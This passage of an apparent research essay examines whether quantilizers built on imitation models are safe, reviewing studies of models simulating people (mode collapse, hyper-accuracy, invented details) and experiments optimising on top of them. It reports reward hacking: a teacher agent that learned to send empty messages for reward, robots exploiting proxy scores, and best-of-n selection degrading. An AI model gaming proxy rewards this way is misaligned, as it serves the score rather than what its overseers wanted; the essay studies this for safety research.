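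This affects the proposal to prompt a model with a description of a good person, because the model may reduce the group that fits the description to its stereotype. In most comparisons, the larger models in the study exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smaller ones, so greater capability alone doesn't seem to remove the problem.

### Asking for the whole distribution

One remedy is to ask for probabilities directly. Chen and colleagues asked each model for single answers and also for estimates of how likely a person with the persona was to choose each option. They then compared the combined estimates with the real distribution.

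| Survey | Divergence, single answers | Divergence, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| US attitudes | 0.056–0.090 | 0.011–0.023 |
| World values | 0.23–0.38 | 0.037–0.046 |

The bottom-right figure leaves out the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, which gave invalid output 85% of the time on that survey. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave invalid output 40% of the time, so its figure covers only the questions it answered. Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Llama model gave no invalid output.

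The improvement is large and suggests that models encode more information about human variety than appears in their answers when they respond as one person. A designer could use the stated probabilities as M and draw from them with an ordinary random number generator. The remaining error is large for a quantilizer, though. The total extra probability, e, is at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence in base 2. The best result in the table is 0.011, so the model misplaced at least 1.1% of its probability on average, and possibly as much as 12%. The capped bound from earlier is informative only when e is smaller than q, so it would give no protection at q = 0.01.

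Most of this misplaced probability probably falls on answers that many people give, where it raises R only slightly. The method also needs a list of options, which is a harder problem. A model can estimate how many school clubs would hold a raffle, but no one can list every plan a club might write. For open-ended tasks, the designer must still draw actions from the model one at a time, and actions drawn this way have the narrowest spread.

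### Fine-tuning on human answers

Training a model further on real responses restores much of the spread. In the Megastudy, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on respondents' earlier answers had a standard-deviation ratio of 0.93, up from 0.63. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini raised the ratio from 0.58 to 0.72.

But Ahn and colleagues found that the averages became less accurate. On a 100-point scale, the typical gap between the model's average answer and people's average answer rose from 8.6 points to 20.3 in the Megastudy, though only from 11.5 to 11.8 in Twin-2K-500. The tuned models also recovered less of what was distinctive about each person's answers.

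When a model's average answer is wrong, a wide spread can be worse for a quantilizer than a narrow one. As a rough illustration, suppose answers follow bell curves, people average 50 with a standard deviation of 26 points (the figure in Twin-2K-500), and the model's average is too high by the typical Megastudy error. Before fine-tuning, the model is about 0.4 times as likely as people to answer 100, and no answer is more than 1.7 times as likely from the model as from people. After fine-tuning, the model is 3.2 times as likely as people to answer 100. If the proxy utility favours high answers, the fine-tuned model is the riskier base distribution, even though its spread is closer to people's.

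The gains may also fail to carry over to new questions. The SocSci210 model was trained on people's answers in 170 experiments. When Ahn and colleagues tested it on 40 others, it produced the narrowest results in the table. For another version of the model, the correlation between its average answers and people's was 0.91 on the experiments it had trained on and 0.50 on the new ones. LeBrun and colleagues saw a similar gap between training sentences and new ones in their artificial language.

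Preference tuning trains a model towards the responses that human raters prefer. Giarimpampa and colleagues cite earlier research finding that this tends to make the model's answers less representative of people's.

### Opinions, actions and rare behaviour

A quantilizer needs the probabilities of actions, but these surveys record what people say. Chen and colleagues name this as a limitation of their work. One of their questions asks how justifiable it is to avoid paying a fare on public transport, and many people who answer "never" may have done it. The noodle experiment has the same weakness, because its respondents only imagined buying noodles. A model could match the answers to both surveys perfectly and still be wrong about how often people dodge fares or how much they buy.

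The list of answers also rules out most inhuman outputs. A simulated respondent can give a listed answer too often, but if it produces something no person would say, the researchers discard it as invalid. An agent writing its own plans would have no such list to constrain it.

The human samples, like Carey's recorded runs, are too small to show very rare behaviour. Even the 91,774 World Values Survey respondents that Chen and colleagues used would include, on average, fewer than one person with a behaviour found in one in 100,000 people.

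The simulated samples are small too. Chen and colleagues collected about 200 answers per question from each model. An output with a probability of 1% has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 draws. If that output had the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it every time.

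## Experiments in which models are too accurate or answer as no person did

Unlike questions about opinions and purchases, some questions have a right answer, and a model can also differ from people by getting these right more often than they do. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) named this error "hyper-accuracy distortion" in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*.

### Simulated people who know the melting point of aluminium

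Aher and colleagues asked OpenAI models ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has and at what temperature gold melts. Each prompt named a person, such as Ms. Huang, and stated that she couldn't look anything up and should make her best guess if unsure. They simulated 1,500 people by combining 500 surnames with three titles. Five of the questions came from an experiment in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), which put 32 questions to 52 real people.

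The table gives the median answer to each of those five questions, with the width of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

| Question | True value | People | text-davinci-003 | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult | 206 | 190 (108) | 206 (0) | 136 (346) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 660 (0) | 435 (887) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 212 (0) | 100 (132) |
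| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 687 (0) | 327 (658) |
| Speed of sound, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 343 (0) | 348 (365) |

Text-davinci-003 was the most advanced of the six models in the original experiment. On each of the ten questions, at least half of its simulated people gave exactly the right answer. (Aher and colleagues write that a majority were right on all ten, but their medians and quartiles don't show that the same simulated people were right every time.) ChatGPT and GPT-4, which the researchers added later, did much the same, although GPT-4 usually rounded the speed of light to 300 million metres per second.

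Davinci, an older model that was not trained to follow instructions and tell the truth, gave a median answer that was wrong on all ten questions. Aher and colleagues therefore suspect that this training causes hyper-accuracy, but OpenAI had not released enough detail for them to confirm it. A designer could use a model without this training, but davinci's answers were more spread out than people's on three of the five questions in the table, so it probably made wild guesses too likely.

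The same error can appear in stories. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who thinks about travelling to the moon. In the story, the child divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

### The ratio for an exact answer

The effect on a quantilizer depends on how many real people were exactly right. Aher and colleagues compare medians and spreads, which limit that number but don't determine it. All five human medians miss the true value, so at most half of the 52 people were exactly right on any of these questions. If the model always gives the exact answer, that answer's probability ratio is 52 divided by the number of people who gave it. The ratio is at least 2, and would be about 10 if five people were right and 52 if only one was. A spread of zero guarantees only that the model gives the exact answer half the time, in which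 case these figures halve.

Lucky guesses would add little to the human share. Moussaïd and colleagues found that people's answers roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a long tail of high guesses. If the aluminium answers follow a lognormal curve with their median and spread, a person has about a 1-in-300 chance of guessing 660 to the nearest ten. Nearly everyone who gives the exact figure must therefore know it. The ratio is usually finite, because hyper-accuracy gives too much probability to answers that some people do give.

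### Management decisions and strategic games

Operations management, the study of decisions about stock, supply and queues, offers a harder test. Many of its standard problems have an optimal answer that people miss in a predictable direction. For example, a shop must often order stock before it knows the demand, and people tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. A hyper-accurate model would order the optimal amount of both.

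In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine such experiments with models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models mostly reproduced the human effects, including irrational ones. In one experiment, both people and models ordered more stock when they paid for it themselves than when customers financed it. This is evidence against general hyper-accuracy, though an earlier study cited in the paper found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed only about half of 18 common human biases.

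The models matched the average effects but often missed the spread of people's decisions, the extreme decisions, and cases where people split into distinct groups. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought the models' distributions closer to people's in some experiments and pushed them further away in others. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out dedicated reasoning models, which might be more likely to find the optimal answer.

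Two other studies suggest that newer or better-informed simulations still lack some human errors. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions and had it predict that person's responses in 19 new studies. They list "hyper-rationality" as one of five distortions. Across 164 outcomes, the simulated average differed from the human average by 0.35 human standard deviations, but this figure doesn't separate hyper-rationality from the other four distortions. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o failed to reproduce people's biases and introduced its own, so a model can lack human errors without being more accurate.

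Strategic games give the most mixed results. In the beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Someone who expects an average of 50 should pick 33, someone who expects others to pick 33 should pick 22, and perfect reasoners who expect the same of everyone else pick 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns at least as much by betraying the other as by cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. In a public goods game, four players each decide how many tokens to put in a shared pot. Each token returns 0.4 to every player, so contributing benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens.

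The table draws on three papers. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tests Qwen 2.5 models in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings, and cites the beauty-contest comparison from earlier work. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) collects 15 studies, including the one-off Prisoner's Dilemma study. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) has models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a grid.

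| Game | Textbook solution for one round | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty contest | 0 | About 37 | About 18 |
| One-off Prisoner's Dilemma (GPT-3.5) | Never cooperate | 37% cooperate | 65% cooperate |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid (Llama 4) | Never cooperate | 37% cooperate | 29% cooperate |
| Public goods game (Qwen 2.5) | Contribute nothing | Start near half, then decline | Flat or rising |

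The models were closer than people to the textbook solution in two rows and further from it in the other two. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 because its average was the nearest to people's among nine models, so its result doesn't show what a typical model would do. Other studies in Teo's collection found that models with better reasoning moved towards the textbook solution in bargaining and that models did worse than people at games that require coordination.

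Playing close to the textbook solution doesn't always mean playing well against people. If people average 37 in the beauty contest, the winning number is about 25. A player who guesses 18 comes nearer to that than a typical person does, but goes too low by assuming that the other players reason further than they do.

Teo proposes that models retrieve the published solutions of famous games, while people fall short of those solutions because their ability to calculate is limited. This would explain the beauty contest results, but not why GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people did. If retrieval matters, accuracy on famous problems may not carry over to new ones. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes in wording that greatly altered a question's meaning made models' answers diverge from people's. This happened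 even with CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in psychology experiments.

### Accuracy over many steps

A model that is modestly more accurate than people on each step can be many times more likely than they are to complete a whole task without a mistake. Suppose people get each of 50 independent steps right 90% of the time, and the model gets every step right. A person completes all 50 without a mistake with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the flawless run is about 194 times as likely under M as under H.

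That figure depends heavily on the steps being independent. If half of people get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 81%, the average is still 90%. But the better half complete the task without error about 60% of the time, so the overall rate is 30% and the ratio is only 3.3. People do vary like this. In the grid experiment, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 in the simulation. Treating everyone as average exaggerates how rare long, consistent runs are.

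Even a ratio of 194 may make little difference on an ordinary task. If flawless runs score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws on real people's runs chooses a flawless run about 52% of the time. Drawing on the always-accurate model instead raises this to 100%, less than double.

### Whether human mistakes are a safeguard

The effect could be larger for harmful plans, though this is an argument and not an experimental finding. Human behaviour arguably does little harm on average partly because people fail when they try to do harm. They make mistakes, run out of patience or give themselves away. A model that copied their aims without their mistakes would then be more dangerous than they are.

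Suppose one person in 10,000 attempts a harmful plan that takes 50 steps, and any mistake ruins it. If people get each step right 90% of the time, about one in 1.9 million succeeds. A model that attempts the plan just as often but never makes a mistake succeeds once in 10,000 cases. If the successful plan gets the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 carries it out about once in 19,000 draws from human behavior and once in 100 draws from the model.

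The reply is that users want accuracy, because nearly all tasks are benign and mistakes on them also do harm. The strength of this argument depends on how the designer uses the model. In the same example, a person makes an average of five mistakes on an ordinary 50-step task, and the model makes none. Under plain imitation, the accurate model does less expected harm unless a successful harmful plan does more harm than about 50,000 ordinary mistakes.

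With q = 0.01, a quantilizer that ranks runs by how few mistakes they contain already avoids most of people's mistakes and makes only about half a mistake per task. The accurate model can prevent only that half a mistake, while it makes the harmful plan nearly 200 times as likely. The accurate model is now worse if the plan does more harm than about 50 mistakes. Selection thus removes most of the benefit of hyper-accuracy and magnifies its risk, provided that the model is as competent at harmful plans as at benign ones, which none of these experiments measured.

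Aher and colleagues tested how often simulated people go along with harm. They recreated Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65%) continued to the end, compared with 75 of 100 simulated participants. With samples this small, chance could explain the difference. The model may also have learned about Milgram's experiment from its training data, though 75 of 100 simulated participants also obeyed in a new scenario that Aher and colleagues wrote to address this concern.

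### Descriptions of things that are not there

In one of the Milgram simulations, a participant stopped the experiment by pressing a red button on the shock generator. The model had invented the button, so no one in Milgram's laboratory could have pressed it. This is an inhuman output rather than something people sometimes do that the model does too often. If people never do something, there is no limit on the harm it could add. The invented button was harmless because it ended the shocks, but a model could invent something worse.

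Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected many more examples in *What Would GPT Click*. They used 12 tests from real website, app and diagram design projects, in which 3,431 people looked at a static image and chose where they would click first to complete a task. GPT-4.1 received the same image and instructions, a description of the participants, and a list of places to click, and estimated how many people would click on each.

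The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of the 45 tasks, but its distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. People clicked on an average of nine different places per task, and the model on about five. The average Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence used in the surveys) was 0.48, which implies that the model put at least 23% of its clicks in the wrong places on average.

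The model sometimes clicked on a search box when most people used the menus, or on a social media button to look for information elsewhere. Kuric and colleagues describe such places as having "zero or very few" real clicks, so the examples mix finite ratios with possibly infinite ones. The list of places kept the model from clicking on anything that wasn't in the image.

Open-ended follow-up questions had no such restriction. Simulated users praised nonexistent icons for their guidance and complained about slow loading, although they were looking at a still picture. One said a task was easy after scanning to the bottom of the page, although everything relevant was at the top. Others claimed long experience with services that people rarely need. Kuric and colleagues also found nonsensical answers, which a quantilizer would be less likely to select.

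GPT-5.2, a newer model, did not fix these problems. With its reasoning mode on, its clicks covered more places than GPT-4.1's, but most measures of how well they matched people's clicks did not change significantly. Its answers to multiple-choice questions were further from people's than GPT-4.1's were. When GPT-4.1 was asked to simulate people one at a time, it nearly always clicked on a single place per task. This would remove most of the spurious clicks, but also most of the clicks people make.

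Mode collapse describes the model's concentration on one place better than hyper-accuracy, the term Kuric and colleagues suggest, because this happened whether or not the place was the right one. The simulated answers to a question about whether users had noticed some essential information fit hyper-accuracy more closely, because they leaned too far towards yes. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform runs such tests with real people, so they may have a commercial interest in showing that simulated users are unreliable.

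The effect of an invented detail on a quantilizer depends on what the proxy utility measures. Suppose the school club's model writes a plan that relies on £20,000 already promised by a sponsor who doesn't exist. The plan ranks near the bottom if the score is based on the money that actually arrives, but the invention may put it at the top if the score is based on an estimate made from the written plan.

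### How many people must not do something

Supporting the claim that nobody would give a particular answer takes a lot of human data. If a fraction p of people would give it, the chance that none of n independent respondents does is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so if none of the n respondents gives the answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

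| Human data with no example of the behaviour | Responses | Rate that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge experiment | 52 | 6% |
| Average click test | 286 | 1% |
| Carey's largest set of robot demonstrations | 3,835 | 0.08% |
| World Values Survey | 91,774 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Sample needed to rule out 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The 3,431 people in the click tests can't count as one large sample, because each test showed different images. If GPT-4.1 put 5% of its clicks on a place that none of 286 people chose, the data would support a ratio of at least about 5. Establishing a ratio of at least 100 for that place would take about 6,000 people, none of whom chose it, and no finite sample could establish an infinite ratio.

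The rule also assumes that the researcher chose the answer before looking at the data. Suppose 100 different answers each have a true rate of 1%. About six of them will be missing from a sample of 286 by chance, and someone who searches for missing answers will find them. To allow for 100 comparisons, the 3 in the rule must rise to about 7.6, so an answer that none of the 286 people gave could still have a true rate as high as 2.7%.

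Open-text responses are also hard to compare, because almost any full sentence will be missing from the human sample. Researchers have to group responses into categories, such as praise for icons, and the result depends on how broad the categories are. A false description could still be one a person would give, because people misremember what they have seen.

The same rule limits how confidently a designer can call human behaviour safe. Even with a perfect imitation, keeping the chance of disaster to at most 1 in 1,000 at q = 0.01 requires a human disaster rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and about 300,000 disaster-free records to support that rate. Reducing q to 0.0001 raises the number of records needed to 30 million.

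Sampling from the imitation model is much easier than collecting human records. If 300,000 independent draws from M in the relevant situation contain no disaster, M's disaster rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, and Taylor's bound applies to M directly, however much M differs from people. But someone must recognise every disaster among those draws, including kinds that nobody anticipated.

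## Experiments that optimise on top of an imitation model

A few experiments directly test what happens when an optimiser selects among an imitation model's outputs, whereas comparisons between models and people only show where the two differ. The experiments use simulated robots, video games, conversations and maths problems. The agents could do no serious harm, but each experiment has some measure of what the designer wanted, as well as the proxy that the agent optimised.

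### Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations

An early test used no human data, so imitation errors played no part. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), agents moved around a grid of 25 squares. One square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, while one, two or four goal squares were worth 0.9 each. Ordinary learning agents couldn't overcome the false reward, but quantilizing helped.

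Carey added human demonstrations in 2019. He took three standard simulated tasks and gave each a proxy utility that differed from the true reward.

| Task | Recorded human runs | Proxy utility | True reward | What a full optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus 1 per step, so faster is better | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
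| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time before the run ends, plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | Score, minus a penalty for time spent between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car runs himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper runs. The pinball games came from a public dataset. For each quantilizer, he trained a neural network on the top fraction q of the runs. His results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 with five random seeds, although his methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

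The quantilizers got more true reward than the full optimisers in all three tasks, but plain imitation, which copies all the runs, was much harder to beat. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation. Most of the advantage over full optimisation therefore seems to come from copying people at all, rather than from copying their best-scoring runs.

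Carey expected the best results in Video Pinball, the only task where his theory gives quantilizers a guarantee, but he didn't get them. The proxy scores may help explain why. A true quantilizer's average proxy score can't fall as q shrinks, because the average is taken over a smaller, higher-scoring group. The scores rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but they showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. Either five seeds were too few to reveal the trend, or the networks failed to reproduce the games they were trained to copy. The second explanation is plausible at q = 0.01, where the networks had only about four games to copy, the top 1% of 380.

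The success in Hopper is also hard to interpret. The demonstrators used keys to push each of the robot's three joints forwards, backwards or not at all, which Carey coded as 1, −1 and 0. The networks predicted the probability of each push, and the robot applied the average push, weighted by those probabilities. If people pushed a joint forwards half the time and left it alone half the time, the robot would always apply a push of 0.5, which no demonstrator could have made with those keys. The policy therefore had both kinds of error, because it lost the variety in people's choices and put all its probability on a movement that people never made.

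It nevertheless produced the best result in the study. An action unlike a human's can evidently be harmless or even useful, and a half-strength push may suit a hopping robot. But the worst thing this robot could do was fall over, so the result is little evidence about tasks in which an unfamiliar action could be disastrous.

Carey names two sources of error, the limited sample of human behaviour and the networks' imperfect copying of it, but he did not measure them separately. One way to isolate the copying error would be to compare each network's true reward with the average true reward of the runs it copied.

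### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested an optimising agent that played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Each time the student replied, the agent earned a reward from 0 to 1, based on how positive a separate program judged the reply to be. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. It also served as the imitation model for the teacher, so the agent had to stay close to what Mixtral would have written in the teacher's place.

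Developers usually keep an agent close to the imitation model with a fixed penalty per token, but Cohen and colleagues couldn't make this work. A small penalty stopped constraining the agent once it had found a good strategy, and a large one kept it from starting to learn. They instead capped the total KL divergence over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats, which could be distributed across the conversation in any way.

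The agents learned to send empty messages. The student usually replied with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, so shorter exchanges allowed more rewards. If an exchange with text takes 50 tokens and earns the full reward of 1, while an empty one takes 10 tokens and earns 0.5, a teacher earns about 5 per conversation by writing text and about 12 by sending empty messages.

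The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. Once a transcript contains several blank turns, Mixtral itself assigns high probability to more of them, so staying silent uses almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could neither do that nor guarantee an empty reply, and it succeeded only moderately.

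GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others, which they took as a sign of insufficient optimisation. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what successful optimisation does, but the remaining runs can't show how often an agent with 10 nats finds the exploit.

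They also retrained agents on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the budget, which halved the budget per token. The agents sent empty messages about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore not very reassuring, because an agent can diverge once from the imitation model to change the course of a conversation and then follow the model's predictions.

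A LessWrong reader replying to Cohen and colleagues suggests checking divergence at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole text. After ten blank turns, another looks normal, but a summary describing a teacher who never speaks would look odd. The reader adds that the idea would need testing, and that a penalty based on the true human distribution should catch the problem anyway.

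### Whether real teachers would do this

Whether the silence was an imitation error depends on how often people would do the same. Cohen and colleagues argue that if an agent always shows some behaviour and stays within its budget of 10 nats from Mixtral, Mixtral must show that behaviour in at least one in e^10, or about 22,000, conversations. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats away from the people Mixtral was supposed to imitate.

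They didn't count any conversations, so this is a judgement about plausibility. The figure also assumes an agent that is always silent, which the 10-nat agents were not. If an agent is silent in 90% of its conversations, Mixtral's own rate of silence could be as low as one in 96,000. At 50%, it could be as low as one in 1.9 billion, which might not exceed the human rate.

Which people H describes also matters. General text may contain many transcripts with blank turns, such as unfilled templates and badly copied web pages. Mixtral could have learned correctly how often blank turns occur in general text and still be wrong about teachers. The result is the same for a designer who trusts real teachers, because the optimiser has found behaviour in the model that those teachers would rarely or never show.

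### How a KL budget compares with q

Since a quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most ln(1/q), each budget corresponds to a value of q.

| KL budget | Matching q |
|---|---|
| 4.6 nats | 1 in 100 |
| 10 nats | 1 in 22,000 |
| 20 nats | 1 in 485 million |

Even the smaller budget in the experiment corresponds to very hard optimisation, since a quantilizer would have to draw about 22,000 conversations for each one it selected to match it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have a much weaker effect. If Mixtral's teacher stays silent throughout one conversation in 22,000, the quantilizer's teacher would do so in at most one in 220 conversations.

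Every quantilizer with q = 1/22,000 stays within 10 nats of its base, but a policy within 10 nats need not be a quantilizer. KL divergence limits only the average log ratio, so an agent can make one action far more likely than the base does if it otherwise behaves like the base.

If M takes an action once in 1.9 billion times, an agent with 10 nats can take it half the time, while a quantilizer with the matching q takes it at most once in 86,000 times. The gap is larger for actions the agent takes less often. With the same 10 nats, the agent could take an action once in 100 times that M takes about once in 10^437 times.

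The silent teacher is therefore good evidence that optimisers can exploit odd behaviour in an imitation model, but weaker evidence about quantilizers. A quantilizer with a tiny q might well choose silence too, since silence scored highly and Mixtral gave it some probability, but nobody ran one on this task.

### Selecting the best of n samples

Best-of-n, the method that Huang and colleagues analysed, is closer to quantilization. It returns the highest-scoring of n answers. It optimises slightly less strongly than a quantilizer with q = 1/n, because about 37% of its choices fall below the top 1/n of answers. At n = 512, its KL divergence is 5.2 nats, compared with at most 6.2 for the matching quantilizer.

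Best-of-n can fail only if the score ranks answers wrongly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate score is optimal for this method, whatever model supplies the answers. Overrated answers can do damage whether or not a person would have written them. When results get worse as n grows, one therefore has to look at the chosen answers to learn whether the harmful ones are answers a person would have written.

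Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a model trained to predict human preferences. They judged the selected answers by whether they were correct. They then tried ignoring the preference score and picking the answer most like Llama's typical ones. To do this, they trained a small network on typical answers to predict the preference model's internal features, and treated large prediction errors as a sign that an answer was unfamiliar.

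| Test | Preference score: best accuracy at any n | Preference score: accuracy at n = 512 | Familiarity alone: accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues blame the decline on unusual answers that the preference model had not learned to judge. The last column supports this explanation, since favouring familiar answers avoided the worst losses. But "unusual" here means unusual for Llama, and an answer that is rare for the model may be common among people, or the reverse. The way the researchers measured unfamiliarity also mattered. When they used a network with random features, combining the measure with the preference score never brought final accuracy on GSM8K above 75%, compared with 81% when they used the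 preference model's own features.

Their main example of a bad choice is an answer to a word problem. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 100 pounds. The chosen answer worked through the steps at length, but halved David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and arrived at 50. It also left out the required final line. The preference model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers. A schoolchild could easily make the same mistake, so this looks like an ordinary human error in an answer that the model overrated because it was long and tidy.

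One example isn't enough to show what most of the failures were like. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is also not a pure imitation model, since its developers trained it further to follow instructions, and some of its odd answers may come from that training.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used something closer to an imitation model, a version of the small open model Pythia that had learned from example answers but had no later training on preferences. Small proxy models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, scored 12,600 of its answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as n increased. But the "true" reward was the score of a larger preference model, so no person checked whether the chosen answers were bad, or whether anyone would have written them.

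A second experiment in the same paper shows that this pattern doesn't require inhuman outputs. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree exactly with the true reward, except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward again rose and then fell as n increased. They had changed only the scores, so a rise followed by a fall is not enough alone to show an imitation error.

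Ordinary disagreement between human raters can also make best-of-n perform worse at fairly small n. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work by Dubois and colleagues, who gave a proxy model a set of comparisons with 25% of the labels wrong, which is about how often real raters disagree. Best-of-n got worse beyond n = 16, which corresponds to q = 0.06. A designer who chose q = 0.01 for safety would be well past that point.

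These tests show that misrated ordinary outputs are enough to spoil the results, but inhuman outputs could still matter. The tests mark an answer right or wrong, or give it a modest score, so an inhuman answer can't do much more damage than a poor human one. They therefore don't test whether inhuman outputs would cause the rare, severe failures that the cost bound is meant to limit.

### Deployed systems

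No known deployed system quantilizes an imitation model. Carey notes that other researchers independently developed a similar method for planning with a learned model of the environment, but that work was also research, not a deployed system.

The widely used method closest to quantilization is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as agents trained this way, with a purely predictive model as the reference. Like quantilization, this method keeps the agent near a model of human text. But a KL penalty doesn't cap the ratio between the agent's probability of taking an action and the reference model's, and a developer can weaken the penalty whenever it limits the score.

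A developer may also train in several rounds and measure each round's divergence from the previous round's result instead of from the original imitation model. The agent can then drift far from the original even if each round's divergence is modest. A strict cap on each round wouldn't prevent this, because two rounds that each make an action at most 100 times as likely can together make it up to 10,000 times as likely.

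The behaviour of current chatbots is therefore poor evidence for or against quantilizers. A chatbot's failure might come from the imitation model, from later training, or from diverging much further from that model than a quantilizer would allow.

### An experiment that would separate the errors

A decisive experiment would have to vary one imitation error at a time and measure the actual damage done by the actions the quantilizer selects. It would need a known human distribution, so it would start with an artificial one, as LeBrun and colleagues did. One language model would stand in for the trusted people and carry out tasks in a simulated office with accounts, customers and rules. The simulator would record every kind of damage, including any that the proxy utility ignores. A second model, M, would learn from samples of the first model's behaviour.

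Because both models give exact probabilities, the researchers could repair M's errors one by one. They would do this by rejecting some of its draws and replacing each rejected draw with a request for help, which ranks below every action. The quantilizer would then run on four base distributions:

1. The stand-in's own distribution, H.
2. M with all its extra probability removed. The researchers accept each action with probability H(a)/M(a), or always if M doesn't exceed H. What remains has missing probability and no extra probability.
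3. M with only its inhuman actions removed. It still gives some human actions too much probability, as collapsed and hyper-accurate models do.
4. M as trained.

To see how to read the results, suppose that in the school club example M has learned to run fraudulent appeals 0.2% of the time, twice the human rate. It also proposes forging a grant application 0.1% of the time, which no member would do and which scores highest. M writes to sponsors 2.7% of the time, compared with 4.9% for people. With q = 0.01, the quantilizers would behave as follows.

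| Base distribution | Sponsor letters | Fraudulent appeals | Forged applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| M with no extra probability | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| M with no inhuman actions | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| M as trained | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of giving too much probability to things people do, and that between the third and fourth is the effect of inhuman actions. In this example, the two effects increase the rate of harmful actions equally. In a real experiment, the researchers would multiply each action's frequency by its measured harm, and a forged application might do far more harm than an appeal.

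The comparison should cover several values of q, since the relative importance of the errors may change as selection becomes stricter. It should also include a version where the designer lowers q until each quantilizer reaches the same average proxy score. Otherwise the experiment would overlook an indirect danger of missing probability, that designers may respond to it by optimising harder. The experiment should also use at least two faulty proxies, one that overrates some ordinary human actions and one that overrates only inhuman ones.

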